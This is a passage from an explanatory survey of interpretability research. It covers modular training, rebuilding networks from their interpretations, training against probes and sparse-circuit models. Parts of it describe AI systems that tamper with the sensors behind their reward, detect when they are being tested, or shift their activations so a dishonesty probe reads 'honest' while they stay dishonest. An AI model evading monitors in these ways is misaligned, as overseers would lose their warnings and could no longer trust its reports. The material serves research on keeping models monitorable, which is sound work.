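Stuhlmüller and Byun think developers could use such systems for tasks whose results come too late to train on, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over 30 years. They also think these systems would be safer. A capable system trained to raise some measure of success may learn to tamper with the sensors or institutions that produce the measure. If people instead approve each step because they understand what it contributes, training doesn't reward tampering with the result. But people's approval is also a measure, and they can approve a flawed step because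 it looks sound.

Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that developers have a strong incentive to train all of a system's parts together, because this can nearly always improve its score on a given measure. For instance, the part of a question-answering system that writes search queries could learn whatever queries lead to highly rated answers. The parts then lose their separate meanings, as the concepts did in the jointly trained image networks that leaked. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of MuZero, a game-playing system with a component that appears to predict the next state of the game. Because MuZero learns all its components together, that component need not represent the game in a way anyone would recognise.

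They suggest that a system could resist this pull by reviewing proposed changes to itself and rejecting any that would make the roles of its parts less distinct. They admit that this would protect only individual systems and would require a fairly clear distinction between parts that have a role and parts that don't. Past experience is also discouraging, since end-to-end training has replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing.

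### Rebuilding a model from its interpretation

Breaking a task into steps by hand requires people to know a good way of doing it. In December 2021, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described a way to get the steps from a trained network instead, drawing on discussions with other alignment researchers:

1. Train a large network in the ordinary way, without trusting it.
2. Use interpretability tools to describe what each part of the network does.
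3. Correct the description wherever the network does something undesirable.
4. For each part of the corrected description, train a small model to imitate a person doing what the description says.
5. Train one large network to imitate the assembled small models, so that it costs about as much to run as the original.

If the original network recognises cars, people might mark the edges in a set of images, and a small model would learn to mark them too. A later model would learn to locate cars from descriptions of where the windows, wheels and car bodies are. Step 4 is a form of intermediate supervision in which the target procedure comes from a network. This could help with a task like addition modulo 113, for which Nanda and colleagues' network used rotations and the textbook method would have been the wrong standard.

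Barnes mainly claims that mistakes in the interpretation should then cause poor performance instead of hidden danger. Suppose one part of the original network detects both wheels and whether the developers are testing it, but the description mentions only wheels. A developer who only audits the original will miss the test detection. The corresponding part of the rebuilt model has learned only what people do when they look for wheels, so it doesn't detect tests. If the original part also helped to recognise round road signs, the rebuilt model will be worse at recognising them, and the developer can measure the drop.

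The claim depends on Barnes's stated assumption that a model trained on human examples will imitate people perfectly on further examples of the same kind. The binary adders that passed thousands of checks and still contained rare errors are a reason for caution. The claim is also more convincing for functions the description leaves out than for harmful ones it includes, because people will faithfully demonstrate a described step if nobody recognises it as harmful. Step 5 adds another risk, because the final network no longer has to keep the parts separate. Barnes answers that developers can still run the slower, assembled version on any example they want to check.

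The proposal has other costs, which Barnes lists:

- Developers would need to understand almost everything the original network does, possibly more than they would need for an audit.
- Training a model for every part would take a great deal of human labelling and computing power. A general model that imitates people on any described part could reduce the labelling.
- If the parts are very small, people can describe them exactly but still not understand what the network is doing overall. If the parts are large, people may be unable to perform them.
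- The network may use concepts that people don't have.

A compromise is to leave some parts uninterpreted, or to place a small ordinary network beside a described part and penalise the model for relying on that network. This has the same drawback for debugging as the bird classifier with 500 unnamed activations beside its 22 concepts. As a first experiment, Barnes suggested taking a well-understood image network, replacing a curve-detecting neuron's output on about 100 images with values chosen by people, and measuring how much accuracy falls.

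### Using interpretability during training

Barnes's method is to interpret one network and then train another. A more direct approach is to use interpretability tools on a network while it is training. Thomas McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued for this approach in February 2026 in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, calling it "intentional design".

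In his example, a model trains on texts that solve maths problems in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches it both to do maths and to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, McGrath uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions, called features, each with a label such as "pirate speech". He estimates how strongly a training text affects feature $i$ with

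$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{i,t}\,(v_i \cdot g_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $z_{i,t}$ is how active the feature is at token $t$, $v_i$ is its direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations there. A developer could then keep the changes related to maths and discard those related to pirates. McGrath notes that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model finds another way to learn the style. He says that other algorithms can do the selection, but that current methods shape only fairly simple behaviours.

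Goodfire's most detailed demonstration uses a simpler method. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false statements by Gemma 3 12B, an open language model from Google. Probes find factual claims in the model's answer and flag those that are probably false. The model then chooses whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim. Other probes estimate whether the retraction or correction is good, and reinforcement learning uses these estimates as rewards. A larger model with web search produced the labels used to train all the probes.

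The complete system made 58% fewer false claims. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors before any correction, 13 from its corrections, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the text as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original model made about 31% fewer false claims when it had the same monitoring and inserted its own corrections. Training helped, but much of the benefit came from the surrounding system. The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so it did not improve just by saying less.

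Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on rewards from the probes for the first 300 training steps, and estimated that using the larger model with web search instead would have cost $344,000. But the larger model also graded the final results, using much the same process that had produced the probes' labels. If it consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the same errors would probably appear in both the labels and the evaluation, although the researchers did check samples by hand.

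### Training a model to satisfy the measurement

Critics worry that training on a measurement of a model's internals can teach the model to score well on the measurement without changing the property it was supposed to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique" in March 2025. *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a response to McGrath's essay, applies the objection to Goodfire and argues that any interpretability technique eventually degrades under such training. The discussion leaves open whether selecting parts of a gradient is different enough to avoid the problem.

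A linear probe shows how it could happen. Suppose the probe gives an activation $h$ the score

$$z(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

and a positive score means "dishonest". Training can lower the score by making the model more honest. It can also shift every activation by $-cw$, where $c$ is a positive number, which lowers the score by $c\lVert w \rVert^2$. If later layers adjust to the shift, the model can be just as dishonest as before while the probe reports that it is honest. The developer has then lost a useful warning as well as failing to fix the behaviour. This would undermine a plan that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has discussed, which is to keep interpretability as an independent test of trained models.

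McGrath accepts this tension and suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training needs fast tools, such as sparse autoencoders. Testing before release can use slower ones, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model. McGrath acknowledges that this solution is still hypothetical and that tools that share an assumption about how models store information may fail together.

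Developers can also make the measurement harder to game. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. The trained model could not raise its reward by rearranging its own activations, because the probes never read them during training. It could still have learned to write text that the probes scored wrongly, but the drop in false claims suggests that this was not the main effect. The reward probes later worked about as well on the trained model as on the original, though the researchers warn that this might change with more training.

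Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that experiments are needed to settle whether developers should train on a model's internals. All training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason why developers may base that reward on a model's outputs but never on its internals. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test. He expects gradient descent to find the easiest solution, so a measurement may remain accurate if behaving well is easier for the model than evading the measurement. He was concerned that regularly retraining a probe during training might leave the model with nothing that probes can read.

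*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tested that method by training language models to reduce a probe's score for harmful or dishonest text. The researchers kept the probe fixed in some runs and updated it after every change to the model in others. Training with a fixed probe for harmfulness produced the failure that Mowshowitz described. The probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but the models still complied with many harmful requests.

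Updating the probe did change behaviour. If the model's activations shifted so that the old probe no longer worked, the updated one could find the difference between honest and dishonest text again. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, the honesty score of Qwen3 14B rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.75 with a combination of linear probes. After training, probes trained from scratch could still separate honest from dishonest text almost perfectly. They scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

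This is evidence against Nanda's worry, at least for these models and amounts of training. The new probes were scored on labelled examples of the same kind as those used for training, so their scores are weaker evidence about unfamiliar forms of dishonesty. The harmfulness results also show a limit of training a model away from something without specifying what it should do instead. The models rarely refused harmful requests outright, and often treated a request as a question about something harmless or wrote broken text.

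In an earlier experiment, Wehner and Fritz (2025, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*) trained a one-billion-parameter model to reply less abusively to abusive comments. The model wrote five replies to each comment and was trained to prefer the one with the lowest toxicity score to the one with the highest. The score came from either a classifier applied to the text or probes applied to the model's activations. The table gives the share of toxic replies and how well three sets of probes, which had played different roles, could detect toxicity after training.

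| Source of the training score | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Probes held out of training | Probes retrained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | None | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. Surprisingly, toxicity was hardest to read from the activations of the model trained without using its activations. Keeping a probe out of training may not be enough to keep it accurate, since ordinary training can change the activations too. Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once and measured toxicity on 100 comments, so the small differences between versions may be due to chance.

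The researchers also tried passing gradients directly through a fixed probe while the model learned to imitate toxic comments. This targeted the probe's measurement more directly but had less effect: 35% of replies were toxic, compared with 38% without the probe. The probe used in training became slightly less accurate, but retrained probes worked as well as before.

### What a supervised value can no longer show

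The same objection applies to intermediate supervision in a milder form. A network can't usually satisfy a loss on the carry by hiding the carry, because the loss compares its output with a known correct value. But the network may still not use the carry to compute its answer, and once training has rewarded it for outputting the right carry, a correct carry is no longer independent evidence that it is following long addition.

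In Bai and colleagues' repaired multiplication network, for example, accurate readouts of the running value would show only that training the network to make that value readable had succeeded. Finding the running value with a probe before the repair would have been more informative, because nobody had yet trained the network to make it readable.

To check a supervised network, developers need to hold something back from training. For a network that adds long numbers, they could hold back any of the following.

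| Held back from training | Possible test | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Some intermediate values | Supervise the carries in some columns and probe for them in the others | Carries that are readable but unused |
| Some inputs | Check the carries in longer sums, or in sums where a carry passes through many columns | Unused carries, and errors on inputs nobody tried |
| Some interventions | Change a carry inside the network and see whether the answer changes to match | Other routes to the answer that matter only on untested inputs |

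If a probe can't find the carry in an unsupervised column, the network might be using a shortcut there or storing the carry in a different form. Interventions can also stop being good evidence once a network has been trained on them. For Gupta and colleagues' networks, passing the swaps used in training did not guarantee passing other interventions.

Hong and colleagues' work on written multiplication is a good template for such a check. They used a probe in training but tested the models by altering the written steps. This gave better evidence than the probe's score because the models had not trained on altered steps. But if a developer keeps retraining a network until it passes a check, that check gradually becomes part of the training, and the developer needs a new one.

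### Making computation easier to trace

Developers who have no target procedure can still make a network's computation simpler. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and many neurons do several unrelated jobs. A person has a better chance of following the computation when each neuron has only a few connections.

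They trained small language models on Python code. After each update, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero, increasing the share of zeros during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then searched each model for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, replacing the activations of everything outside the circuit with their averages.

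These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. They could perform the tasks on their own, and removing them from the full model severely damaged its performance. The searches may have missed other parts that matter in particular cases, and Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require stricter tests.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a circuit that decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another records which type it is. When the quoted text is about to end, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type, and the model writes the matching one. The circuit has nine connections. Nobody gave the model these steps, but a person can read them from its weights and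 see that they are right.

The researchers found a fault through another circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text. Over 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2, while a simple list with one averages 0.1. Over 40 tokens, the nested list averages only 0.05, so it looks less nested than the short simple list.

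Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. They could also make it write too many by adding an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. By reading the circuit, the researchers could explain why the model worked on short lists and predict where it would fail, without any reference trace. They still had to know what a correct answer was, and a repair would have to make the model count in a way that doesn't depend on the length of the text.

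Other circuits were harder to explain, and even the simple ones each took a researcher about a day. A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the remaining non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Barnes's method would need such detailed explanations for a whole network.

The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the most capable models. They are trying to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with small networks that translate between the two sets of activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became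 much more likely to write a single quotation mark.
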